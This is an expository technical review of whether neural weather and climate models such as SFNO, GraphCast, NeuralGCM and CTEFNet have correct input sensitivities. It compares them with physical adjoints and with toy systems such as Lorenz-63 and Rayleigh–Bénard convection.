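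The target was the mean kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours after the start:

K = (1/2N) Σ (u² + v²)

Here u and v are the west–east and south–north winds at each of the N grid points in the box. SFNO forecast the storm well, with a typical error in kinetic energy over the bay of 58 m²/s², compared with 82 m²/s² for ECMWF's physical model. The comparison may favour SFNO, because the errors are measured against ERA5 and only SFNO started from ERA5.

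Both models' winds were most sensitive to moisture in a narrow filament west of the Azores, inside an atmospheric river about 700 kilometres wide that stretched towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament strengthened the later winds, while more moisture on either side weakened them. A sharper contrast in moisture would therefore have strengthened the storm, much as Errico found for the 1982 cyclone. The temperature sensitivities followed the same band. For the south–north wind, both models' maps had an S-shaped pattern off the coast of Portugal.

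The models' sensitivities also matched in a vertical slice across the atmospheric river. Both had neighbouring areas of positive and negative sensitivity to humidity, in roughly the same place and tilted against the slope of the warm front.

The maps differed in detail. SFNO's strongest sensitivities were generally weaker than those of COAMPS, but the totals over the whole map were similar. Baño-Medina and colleagues think SFNO gives some weight to irrelevant places. Its patterns were also coarser, even though its grid is finer than the 45-kilometre COAMPS grid used for these maps. The maps agree on the location of the moisture filament, but both grids are too coarse to confirm the researchers' estimate that it was about 40 kilometres wide, which is less than one COAMPS grid box and less than two of SFNO's.

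SFNO's sensitivities to geopotential at 700 hectopascals formed a train of waves. As the lead time grew from 24 to 48 hours, the waves moved west, away from the bay, as expected for weather that travels east. This is a fairly easy test, though, and Rasp and Thuerey's early network also passed it despite its implausible link to Hawaii.

### Changing the starting state

Baño-Medina and colleagues also used the sensitivities to change SFNO's starting state x:

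Δx = 0.4 × (x₃₆ − x₀)² × ∂K/∂x

The squared term is the change in that variable over the 36-hour forecast. It gives more weight to variables that change a lot, so that wind, temperature and moisture changes are comparable. The factor of 0.4 keeps the changes similar in size to typical analysis errors, which reach about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 kelvin for temperature.

Adding these changes raised the kinetic energy over the bay by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting them lowered it by up to the same amount. The effect grew as it travelled with the storm, and the rest of the region hardly changed. As a control, Baño-Medina and colleagues moved the changes 20 degrees west, or 20 degrees west and 25 degrees north, to places where the sensitivity was low, and the forecast stayed almost the same.

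COAMPS had responded similarly to changes calculated from its own adjoint. But each model received its own set of changes, so this doesn't show that COAMPS would respond to SFNO's changes. Running COAMPS from SFNO's changed state would be a stronger test. Pu and colleagues ran this kind of test on another pair of models by putting changes from FuXi into WRF.

The changes altered surface pressure less in SFNO than in COAMPS, although the winds responded similarly in both models. Winds and pressure are closely linked in a real storm, and Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that SFNO has not fully learned such links between variables.

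### Upper-level sensitivity and the reliance on geopotential

SFNO also had a positive sensitivity to humidity high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical principle connecting this humidity to the wind near the surface a day and a half later, and they suspect a spurious correlation. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that other AI models have similar problems near the top of their grids.

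In standardised units, SFNO's forecast was much more sensitive to geopotential than to any other variable. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same for two typhoons, Lupit and Nuri. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables instead of taking it as an input, so there is no COAMPS sensitivity map for geopotential to compare with SFNO's.

The overlap between geopotential and temperature can also make two models look different when they agree. Suppose that warming the lower half of the atmosphere by 1 kelvin, which makes it 20 metres thicker, raises the target by 10 in both models. A physical model that calculates geopotential from temperature has a temperature sensitivity of 10 per kelvin. An AI model that takes both as inputs might have sensitivities of 4 per kelvin and 0.3 per metre of thickness, which gives the same total, 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10. Its temperature map alone would look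 less than half as strong as the physical model's. An analyst could avoid this by comparing the total effect of a physically consistent change in each model.

### How much one storm can show

Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative. They compared the maps by eye, with a different colour scale for each variable, which makes shapes easier to compare than sizes. They list four differences between the calculations:

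- The starting states came from different analyses.
- The models have different variables. SFNO's temperature map, for example, stands beside a COAMPS map for potential temperature, which adjusts for pressure.
- The grids and vertical levels differ.
- COAMPS included vertical wind in the kinetic energy, and SFNO did not.

The last of these probably matters little, because Doyle and colleagues found that the adjoint's sensitivities changed little when they doubled or halved the size of the target box or made it several kilometres deeper.

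The choice of humidity variable could matter more. SFNO takes in relative humidity at each level, while COAMPS uses specific humidity, the mass of vapour in each kilogram of air. Warming air by 1 kelvin raises its vapour content by about 7% if relative humidity is held constant, but leaves it unchanged if specific humidity is. Even two perfect models would therefore have somewhat different sensitivities to temperature if they used different humidity variables.

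Another objection is that SFNO's training data, which covered 1979 to 2015, included Xynthia, so the network might have memorised the storm instead of learning how such storms work. Baño-Medina and colleagues reply that they were testing relationships between variables, not forecast accuracy, and that the storm was too small a part of the training data to have much effect. It appeared in 0.01% of the training samples and covered 0.06% of the globe. SFNO's training also did not specifically target 36-hour forecasts.

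This reply is reasonable, because training rewards a network for the right forecast from each state, not for the right response to a change in that state, so even a memorised storm would not necessarily have correct sensitivities. But Baño-Medina and colleagues also argue that physically coherent patterns would be evidence against overfitting and that an unphysical pattern would suggest it. By that standard, the upper-level sensitivity suggests that SFNO overfitted. Testing a storm from after 2015 would avoid the question of memorisation.

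CW3E's *Publication Notice* (2025), from the Californian research centre that led the study, suggests that AI sensitivities could sometimes replace computationally demanding physical models. The Xynthia result is encouraging, but it covers only one well-forecast storm at one lead time.

### GraphCast and NeuralGCM against MPAS-A

Data assimilation puts stricter demands on sensitivities. One common method uses an adjoint to calculate how an observation should change the estimated state of the atmosphere, so errors in the adjoint directly affect the next forecast's starting state. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) tested whether GraphCast and NeuralGCM were good enough for data assimilation in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, a version of which appeared in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2026.

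Two tests showed that the GraphCast gradients accurately describe how the model responds to small changes in its input. The tangent-linear model predicted the effect of these changes almost perfectly, and the adjoint agreed with the tangent-linear model to 15 digits. Any strange sensitivities therefore come from GraphCast itself, not from errors in the calculation.

Tian and colleagues used MPAS-A, a global physical model, as the reference. Their test case started at midnight UTC on 1 January 2022. They changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream, at 250 hectopascals, and used the tangent-linear models to follow the effect for six hours. They then ran the adjoints, with the temperature at the same point six hours later as the target.

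In the forward test, both models produced a wave-like response downstream, but the responses differed in size and reach, and a vertical slice showed opposite signs at the jet core. Unlike MPAS-A, which had no response at the original point, GraphCast had a strong one there that extended up and down through the atmosphere. A physical response should have moved away from that point, since air in a jet of 50 metres per second travels about 1,080 kilometres in six hours.

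The adjoint results varied by input:

| Input | GraphCast | MPAS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Sensitivity only at the target point | Wave pattern upstream |
| West–east wind | Similar pattern upstream, but noisier, plus a strong spot at the target point | Smooth pattern upstream |
| Specific humidity | Pattern reaches about as far upstream but is about ten times stronger, plus a strong spot at the target point | Much weaker pattern upstream |

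The upstream structure was therefore missing only for temperature. GraphCast's wind sensitivities were about the right size and in the right place, but in vertical slices they were noisy at many heights. Its humidity sensitivities were strongest above 250 hectopascals, where MPAS-A had no matching pattern.

NeuralGCM did better. It solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses neural networks for processes such as cloud formation and radiation. Its temperature and wind sensitivities extended upstream as they should, but they were also noisy at several heights, especially for temperature. Tian and colleagues think the noise comes from the neural networks.

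GraphCast's design may explain the spot at the target point. Because the model adds the network's output f(x) to the current state x, the forecast's sensitivity to the same variable at the same point is

1 + ∂f/∂x

For a disturbance to move away completely, the network's part has to be exactly −1. Real weather never contains a spike at a single grid point, so the network had little chance to learn from its training data how to remove one. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the fault appearing exactly where they made the change.

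The tenfold difference in sensitivity to humidity is harder to interpret because the MPAS-A adjoint covers only the model's dynamical core, the part that moves air around the grid. It leaves out convection, condensation and radiation. In the real atmosphere, extra vapour has much of its effect by condensing and releasing heat, so some of the difference may arise because the adjoint understates the sensitivity to humidity. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem, and the missing physics would not explain the spot of strong sensitivity at the target point.

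Converting to physical units may also exaggerate the noise at high altitudes. Air above the 250-hectopascal level is so dry that its humidity has a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it could turn even slight noise in the network into a large sensitivity per gram of vapour.

### Evidence from data assimilation systems

Other researchers have tested, without computing gradients, how AI models respond to small changes. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, a NOAA team adjusted the starting state to fit one pressure measurement in the North Pacific, then ran GraphCast, SFNO and a physical model for six hours. Near the measurement, the horizontal pattern of the response was similar in all three. But both AI models responded too strongly, and their responses extended too far up. The physical model also produced a gravity wave, a ripple that spreads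 out as the air returns to balance. The wave was weak in SFNO and absent in GraphCast.

When the NOAA team used GraphCast, SFNO and Pangu-Weather to assimilate real pressure measurements every six hours, all three became unstable within four weeks. Small-scale noise built up in GraphCast and SFNO.

Toedtli and colleagues had more success with another arrangement. They used GraphCast only to forecast the differences between 20 ensemble members, and took the central forecast from MPAS, a full physical model. The differences show how errors in one variable relate to errors in others, and so how far an observation should affect its surroundings. Over a month of real observations, this system matched or slightly outperformed one that used MPAS for everything, except near the top of GraphCast's grid, where it did worse, probably in part because the two models' grids didn't match.

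The ensemble differences in this system are closer to real analysis errors than a spike at one point is. Regular recentring on the physical model's analysis may stop GraphCast's errors from building up. The result is good evidence that GraphCast handles realistic small changes well over six hours. It doesn't show that each sensitivity is correct, because errors in different sensitivities can cancel when many inputs change together.

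In a presentation at an ECMWF workshop, Penny makes the more general criticism that models such as GraphCast have the opposite fault, a "dead" Jacobian. On this argument, because the models learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, their gradients should suppress the growing disturbances that make those outcomes differ. SFNO's weak peaks for Xynthia would fit this. But responses in the six-hour tests were too strong, and changes do grow in AI models over several days, as in the typhoon experiments by Pu and colleagues. Suppression may affect some scales and lead times, but it doesn't describe all of the faults.

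### More than 100 cases, and forecasts beyond ten days

Doyle and Lloveras provide the broadest comparison so far. In a 2026 presentation from the Naval Research Laboratory, they report that AI sensitivities agree with those of physical adjoints for forecasts of about 48 hours, with a correlation of at least 0.7 in more than 100 cases. As an example, they show how rain in the California floods of February 2019 depended on water vapour at 700 hectopascals two days earlier in both GraphCast and COAMPS. The laboratory's COAMPS adjoint includes moist processes (Doyle and Reynolds, 2024, *Diagnosing Forecast Sensitivity of Atmospheric Rivers Using an Adjoint*), so it is a better reference for humidity than the MPAS-A adjoint.

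The presentation doesn't explain how the cases were chosen, which variables were compared or what area the correlation covers. These choices matter because, if both maps are near zero over most of the globe and strong around the same storm, the correlation can be high even if the details near the storm differ.

Correlation also ignores size. If every sensitivity in one map were ten times its counterpart in the other, the correlation would still be 1. GraphCast could therefore reach 0.7 for humidity and still have the tenfold error that Tian and colleagues reported. Even ignoring size, a correlation of 0.7 means that one map accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49).

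Doyle and Lloveras describe GraphCast's sensitivities as dynamically consistent and valid to beyond ten days. Adjoints of physical models aren't valid for that long, so they can't be used to check this claim. The supporting evidence comes from a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro. The sensitive areas tilted upstream with height, as they do in adjoint studies, and the optimised changes initially grew by drawing energy from temperature contrasts, as theory predicts. These results are encouraging, but they don't test the sensitivities beyond five days.

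Whether a ten-day gradient is valid also depends on the size of the change. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so they grow roughly a thousandfold in ten days (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A change of 0.001 kelvins could grow to about 1 kelvin. A typical analysis error is far larger, and its effect would stop being proportional to its initial size long before day ten, so the gradient may be useless for estimating that effect even if it is exactly right for the tiny change.

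Even in the five-day optimisation for Storm Pedro, nonlinear effects altered the pattern of the changes between rounds, so the first gradient alone was an incomplete guide.

Researchers could still check long-range sensitivities without an adjoint by running a physical model from the initial state that the AI model's gradients suggest, as Pu and colleagues did for a five-day forecast. At ten days, they would need an ensemble of such forecasts to separate the effect of changing the initial state from chaotic differences.

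### Why the results differ

The three gradient comparisons asked quite different things of the models:

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Doyle and Lloveras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM | GraphCast in the example shown |
| Target | Mean kinetic energy over a bay | Temperature at one point | Rain in the example shown |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours | About 48 hours |
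| Reference | COAMPS, with moist processes | MPAS-A, without moist processes | COAMPS in the example shown |
| Comparison | By eye, one storm | By eye, one date shown | Correlation, over 100 cases |

The choice of AI model is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because the same model could do well in one test and badly in another. GraphCast did badly in the jet stream, but its sensitivities resembled those of the COAMPS adjoint in the laboratory's work. SFNO did well for Xynthia but responded too strongly and too far up in the NOAA team's six-hour test.

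The target probably matters more. The box over the Bay of Biscay contains about 500 SFNO grid points. If each point's sensitivity map had independent noise, averaging over the box would reduce the noise by a factor of more than 20 compared with a single-point target. Neighbouring points share some of their noise, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

A longer lead time can also hide some faults. If each six-hour step wrongly left 30% of a disturbance where it started, the fault would be obvious after one step, but after six steps less than 0.1% of the disturbance would remain there (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). Other errors grow with lead time, so a longer forecast is not always an easier test.

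Resolution probably explains some of the difference in sharpness and strength between the Xynthia maps, but it is less likely to explain a response that stays at one grid point.

These studies suggest that, for an area-wide target one or two days ahead, AI models' sensitivities are often right about which region matters and in which direction. They are less reliable for a single point, near the top of the model, and in their size and vertical structure. A forecaster choosing where to send an aircraft mostly needs to know the region, but a data assimilation system also needs accurate sizes and vertical structure.

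This reading is tentative because none of the studies varied one factor at a time. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* points out that the AI and physical models in such comparisons differ in processes, variables, grids, starting states and targets. Any of these differences could produce a mismatch even if the network had learned its sensitivities correctly. To rule them out, researchers would need to train a network on data from a physical model and compare its sensitivities with those from the same model's adjoint.

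## Whether accurate forecasts imply correct sensitivities: tests on systems with known equations

Small systems with known equations allow the matched comparison that the studies of weather models lacked. A researcher solves the equations to produce training data, trains a network on the data, and differentiates the same equations to get the correct sensitivities. A difference between the network's sensitivities and the correct ones suggests a fault in what the network learned.

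### The Lorenz equations and their emulator

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, now known as Lorenz-63. Its state consists of three numbers. Roughly speaking, x is the speed at which the fluid overturns, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. They change according to

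dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the system is chaotic. Plotted in three dimensions, its states form two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. The state circles one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. Two nearly identical states on a lobe usually stay close together over a short forecast, but in the region between the lobes, a tiny difference can determine which lobe the state enters next.

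Differentiating the equations gives the sensitivity of each rate of change to each variable:

| Rate of change | Per unit of x | Per unit of y | Per unit of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| dz/dt | y | x | −8/3 |

In the middle of the corridor, x and y are close to zero, so z has almost no effect on either of them. A correct sensitivity map should show this.

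Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network, or emulator, to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. They trained it on 128,000 states, and its forecasts for new states explained 99.99% of the variation (R² = 0.9999). Its gradients also passed the simple check above, since y mattered most in the corridor, followed by x, and z mattered very little.

Higgs and colleagues then compared seven attribution methods with the equations. They calculated three references, because sensitivities and contributions measure different things. For each reference, they applied a method's formula to the sensitivities from the equations, without using the network.

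| Family | Methods | Reference calculated from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | Sensitivities from the tangent-linear model |
| Contribution with a built-in baseline | Input×Gradient and three LRP rules | Each sensitivity multiplied by the input's value |
| Contribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values | Sensitivities averaged along the line from the baseline, multiplied by the input's distance from it |

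At 500 sampled states, the seven methods' scores fell into these three families. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another family. The exception was LRP's alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which discards opposing influences and matched its own family's reference less well.

The measure of agreement affects how clearly the families separate. The signs of the scores agreed with the matching reference 90% to 100% of the time, but they also agreed with the wrong one 65% to 76% of the time, because all three references depend on the same sensitivities. An analyst who checked only the signs might conclude that a contribution method gives a passable estimate of sensitivity.

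### Least accurate where the forecasts are best

These correlations pool all the states, so the large sensitivities in the unstable corridor strongly affect them. Higgs and colleagues also compared the scores with the references one state at a time. Agreement was best in the corridor and worst on the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate.

They related both results to the system's anisotropy at each state, which is how much more the system stretches a small change in one direction than in another. Anisotropy is high in the corridor. As anisotropy increased, the mismatch with the matching reference decreased for six of the seven methods (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80). The forecast error increased with anisotropy (rank correlation 0.23).

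Their explanation is that forecasting well on the lobes is easy. Errors hardly grow there over 0.25 time units, so a network can have many different wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Forecasting in the corridor is harder for any model, and the network's sensitivities there followed the system's main direction of growth, which suggests that it had learned the local dynamics.

A correlation of 0.23 is weak, so many states must depart from the trend in forecast error. Part of the trend in agreement may come from the measure, which compares the overall pattern of the nine sensitivities at a state. Where one direction of growth dominates, a network can score well by getting that direction right, even if it gets the others wrong, but on the lobes it has to get more directions right.

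### How a small forecast error can hide a large sensitivity error

The toy model of wind and moisture shows how accurate forecasts and wrong sensitivities can go together. Suppose that a network has learned the two-step wind with a tiny ripple added:

w'' = 0.64w + 0.105q² + 0.01 sin(100q)

The ripple changes the forecast by at most 0.01, so for a wind of 10 and a moisture of 4, the network forecasts between 8.07 and 8.09 instead of 8.08. But the ripple's slope is cos(100q), which varies between −1 and 1, so near q = 4 the network's sensitivity to moisture can be anything from about −0.16 to 1.84, when the correct value is 0.84. Training the network to forecast accurately does almost nothing to remove the ripple.

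The other difficulty is that training data cover only some directions of change, as in the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal. In Lorenz-63, differences between states grow in one direction and shrink in another, at average rates (Lyapunov exponents) of about 0.9 and 14.5 per time unit. The shrinking reduces a difference about two-million-fold in one time unit, so the system's states lie very close to a set of sheets. The data contain a lot of information about changes along a sheet and almost none about changes away from it.

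Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found errors where this reasoning predicts them. They trained networks on 10,000 Lorenz-63 states. One network's average error in the rates of change was below 5%, and it reproduced the growth rate of 0.9 fairly well, but it got the shrinking rate wrong. Its long simulations also had the wrong average state. Park and colleagues then trained networks of the same types to match the equations' Jacobian as well as their values. With training on values alone, the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents had been between 9.7 and 22.2, depending on the type of network. Adding the Jacobian reduced it to about 0.05 or less. The networks could therefore represent the right sensitivities, but training on values alone had not produced them.

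Noise in the training data makes the problem worse. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) trained a network on Lorenz-63 data with added noise equal to 10% of the natural variation. With standard training, the network's rates of change were still moderately accurate over most of the system's states, but the paper describes its Jacobians as "completely erroneous". This matters for weather models because ERA5 also contains errors, although those errors vary smoothly in space and time, unlike the independent noise in this experiment.

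### Four networks and a convecting fluid

Higgs and colleagues tested only one network, on a system with three variables. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, by Chen, Zhan and colleagues, compares four networks on a system with about 25,000 variables. The system is Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the flow in a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, which Lorenz had simplified to get his three equations. Warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks, forming circulating cells.

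Chen and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional version on a grid of 128 by 64 points, with temperature and two velocity components at each point. They trained all four networks on the same 50 simulations, with the same error measure and training schedule, and tested them on 20 more. FNO and AFNO represent the flow as a sum of waves, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention layers.

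All four produced stable forecasts over 100 steps, with average errors below about 12% of the size of the fields. Chen and colleagues then chose the mean temperature in a small box 20 steps ahead as the target and compared each network's sensitivities with those from the simulation's own adjoint. They used two measures. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two maps and ignores their overall strength:

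C = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

Here ĝ is the network's map and g is the adjoint's. The value is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The relative error, ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖, also includes differences in strength.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
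| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

The second-best forecaster matched the adjoint no better than the worst one. A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks had average errors above that. The averages also suggest that the sensitivities of FNO and Swin Transformer were roughly twice as strong overall as they should have been.

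In Chen and colleagues' example, the adjoint's early temperature sensitivity forms a long band beside a plume that later enters the box. IFactFormer-RB reproduces this band. Swin Transformer breaks it into patches of opposite sign, with values that are too large near the box and little sensitivity along much of the plume's path. An analyst using the Swin Transformer map would look for the cause of the warming in the wrong place.

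Another forecast measure, the error in the Nusselt number (how much heat the convection carries), gave some indication of this. Swin Transformer's error grew until it was larger than AFNO's, but the networks differed much less on this measure than in the comparison with the adjoint.

Chen and colleagues also checked the gradients by applying the same set of finite changes to the starting state in the simulation and in each network. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well except for the largest changes, so most of the changes were small enough for a linear estimate. Each network's gradient also closely predicted that network's own response. The gradients therefore described the networks accurately, and the networks themselves responded differently from the simulation. IFactFormer-RB's responses were the most accurate, followed by those of AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer.

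Because of these wrong responses, an ensemble forecast from Swin Transformer would represent the range of possible outcomes less accurately than one from FNO, although Swin Transformer's single forecasts are better.

### Whether long rollouts expose wrong sensitivities

One might expect a long rollout to reveal these faults, because the model has to work from its own slightly wrong states. If eₙ is the forecast error after n steps, the next error is approximately

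eₙ₊₁ ≈ Jeₙ + dₙ

where J is the network's Jacobian and dₙ is the new error it makes in that step. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, point out that ordinary training and validation control only dₙ, while researchers rarely examine J.

Suppose the real system multiplies an error by 1.1 at each step and the network multiplies it by 1.3. If each step adds a new error of 0.01, the network's total error after ten steps is 0.43. With the correct factor of 1.1, the same one-step errors would total 0.16, so the network's sensitivities make the forecast error 2.7 times as large.

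Bangera and Gupta (2026) measured this ratio for small networks trained on four chaotic equations in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* In 34 of the networks the ratio was at most 1.25, so these networks passed on their errors much as the true equations would. In 20 others it was at least 4. Further training to match the equations' Jacobian reduced the forecast error by more than 10% in all 20, but in only one of the 34. Rollouts can thus expose wrong sensitivities, but only if a researcher can separate the network's excess error growth from the growth that chaos makes unavoidable, which requires more than the size of the forecast error.

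A ratio close to 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bangera and Gupta show that a wrong Jacobian adds to the forecast error at each step only through its effect on the error already present. Their equations have 256 grid points, so the error at any one step points in one of 256 independent directions, and the network's response to changes in the other 255 doesn't affect that step's forecast. The error changes direction during the rollout, which tests more of the Jacobian, but no rollout tests the directions that the errors never take.

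Ainslie and colleagues give an example of such an untested response in their study of 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos. Some of the models estimate a rate of change and add it up over time, which keeps their error growth low. The true equation damps the finest ripples so strongly that they vanish within one step. These models' learned rate of change responds about a million times too weakly to do this, so they carry the ripples forward almost unchanged. This does little harm at first, because the system's states contain hardly any ripples that fine. The spurious response that Tian and colleagues found at a single grid point in GraphCast may have a similar origin.

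### The argument from forecast skill

People who read an accurate model's sensitivity map as a description of the atmosphere rely, often without stating it, on an argument like this:

1. The model makes accurate forecasts of weather that it did not see in training.
2. A model can do that only if its forecasts respond to changes in the input as the real atmosphere does.
3. Its sensitivities are therefore correct.

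The conclusion follows if both premises are true. There is good evidence for the first, but the experiments on known systems contradict the second. The Swin Transformer forecast new cases accurately but responded wrongly to changes in the input, as did the Lorenz-63 network on the stable lobes.

The second premise, that accurate forecasts imply correct sensitivities, does not always hold. A sensitivity compares two forecasts, one from the actual state and one from a slightly altered state. If the atmosphere never produces the altered state, accuracy on real weather is little evidence that the forecast from that state is accurate. Even if both forecasts are accurate to within 0.01, their difference can be off by 0.02, which is a large error when the alteration has only a small effect.

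By the same reasoning, an accurate model is likely to respond correctly to a large change between two realistic states, even if its gradient at either state is wrong. In the toy model, raising the moisture from 4 to 5 adds 0.945 to the wind, and the network with the ripple gets this right to within 0.02, or about 2%. Raising the moisture by only 0.01 adds 0.0084, and the ripple can alter that by more than 0.009. Accuracy on large changes may partly explain why GraphCast handled the differences between ensemble members well in Toedtli and colleagues' system.

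A weaker claim is that forecast skill makes correct sensitivities more likely. The convection results are consistent with this, since the network with the best forecasts also had the best sensitivities, but four networks are too few to estimate how strong the link is. In the Lorenz-63 results, the most accurate forecasts tended to have the least accurate explanations, which is evidence against using skill to decide which of a model's sensitivities to trust.

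### El Niño, where no adjoint exists

For many forecasting problems, researchers have neither exact equations nor a trusted adjoint. One is predicting El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. Chen and colleagues studied a network called CTEFNet, which takes in 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data and predicts sea surface temperature in a region of the equatorial Pacific for the next 24 months. Its forecasts have useful skill up to 20 months ahead. Chen and colleagues averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They then checked the result using three kinds of indirect evidence in place of an adjoint.

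To test whether the pattern was consistent across events, they first kept only the grid points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero, and checked that the pattern remained when they left out any one event, including the very strong El Niños of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16. They then changed the sea temperatures and winds in three ocean regions, following the anomalies observed before each event, and reran the network. Its predictions changed by close to the amount the gradients implied.

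The remaining evidence was that the sensitivities agreed with known physics. About nine months before an event, the prediction became sensitive to warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits a feedback in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the predicted Pacific temperature, consistent with earlier research on El Niño.

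The three kinds of evidence differ in strength. All the sensitivities came from one trained network, so their consistency across events may reflect its fixed parameters as much as the ocean's behaviour. The test with changed inputs shows that the gradients describe CTEFNet correctly, but not that they match the ocean's own sensitivities. All four convection networks passed the same kind of test, including the two whose sensitivities barely resembled the adjoint's.

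Only the agreement with known physics concerns the real ocean. It is good evidence that CTEFNet uses sensible precursors, but the network could still be relying on a variable that is merely correlated with the true cause. Chen and colleagues describe the agreement as consistency with established dynamics, not direct validation. They could strengthen the case by checking whether several separately trained networks agree, as Krell and colleagues did.

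### How far the results apply to weather models

The experiments prove that accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct sensitivities. They can't show how wrong the sensitivities of GraphCast or AIFS are, and Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether operational models have the same gap between forecast skill and the accuracy of explanations.

Higgs and colleagues regard Lorenz-63 as a best case because it has only three variables and its equations are fully known. Their network was also trained on far more states than the system has variables, which is not true of GraphCast. Weather variables are much more strongly correlated than those of Lorenz-63, which leaves more room for wrong sensitivities.

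Other differences might favour weather models. Chen and colleagues trained their convection networks to predict a single step, whereas GraphCast's training on longer rollouts penalised at least some kinds of excessive error growth. Each of the two main experiments also used a single training recipe, and a different one might have changed the ranking. Chen and colleagues suspect that the designs of their networks explain the differences in sensitivity, but say this remains a hypothesis until someone separates the effect of design from those of network size, training and the smoothness of the network's components. These results therefore do not show that one type of weather model has better sensitivities than another.

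Training on sensitivities as well as states can reduce the problem if the equations are available. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, did this for a turbulent flow and cut the final error of a long rollout from 0.276 to 0.086. But ERA5 provides no sensitivities to train on. Ko and colleagues' method needs none, because it learns from how groups of similar states spread apart, and it greatly improved the Jacobians of systems with up to six variables. However, it needs many past states close to each training state, and global weather hardly ever comes close to repeating itself.

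A matched test for a realistic weather model may now be possible. The differentiable regional model in *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* includes radiation, land surface, turbulence and convection. Researchers could train a network on its output and compare the network's sensitivities with the model's, as Chen and colleagues did for convection. The known discrepancies in WRF-JAX's gradients are small compared with the 60% to 200% errors in the convection networks, so the gradients would be accurate enough to reveal errors of that size. But the published check of those gradients probably covers well under a day of weather.

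## From influence to physical mechanism: the argument and the perturbation tests

Even if a network responds to humidity by the right amount, it may not reproduce the chain of rising air, condensation and falling pressure that strengthens the winds in a real storm. To get from an attribution map to the claim that a model has learned the mechanism, one needs an argument like this:

1. The attribution correctly describes how the model responds to its inputs.
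2. Those responses match the atmosphere's, or those of a trusted physical model.
3. Such a match would be unlikely unless the model had learned the mechanism.
4. The model has therefore probably learned the mechanism.

For gradients, a finite-difference test can establish the first premise, and the comparisons with physical adjoints partly support the second. The third depends on whether a model without the mechanism could match the adjoints equally well.

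### A model that remembers storms

Imagine two versions of the toy model. One calculates moisture's effect on the two-step wind with the formula 0.105q². The other instead stores the effect observed in past storms at moisture values of 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 6, the wettest on record, and draws straight lines between those points. Beyond 6, it extends the last line.

| Moisture | Effect on wind: equation | Effect on wind: interpolator | Sensitivity: equation | Sensitivity: interpolator |
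|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

For an ordinary storm, the two models' sensitivities differ by just over 1%, so a reader could not tell from a sensitivity map which model produced it. But at a moisture of 10, the interpolator's sensitivity is over 40% too low.

Real networks may have something in common with the interpolator. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe AI models as reviving the old idea of forecasting from similar past weather. Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that close matches for a whole hemisphere would take impractically long to occur. Selz and Craig think AI models probably find local matches instead and generalise from them, which would explain why a few decades of data are enough.

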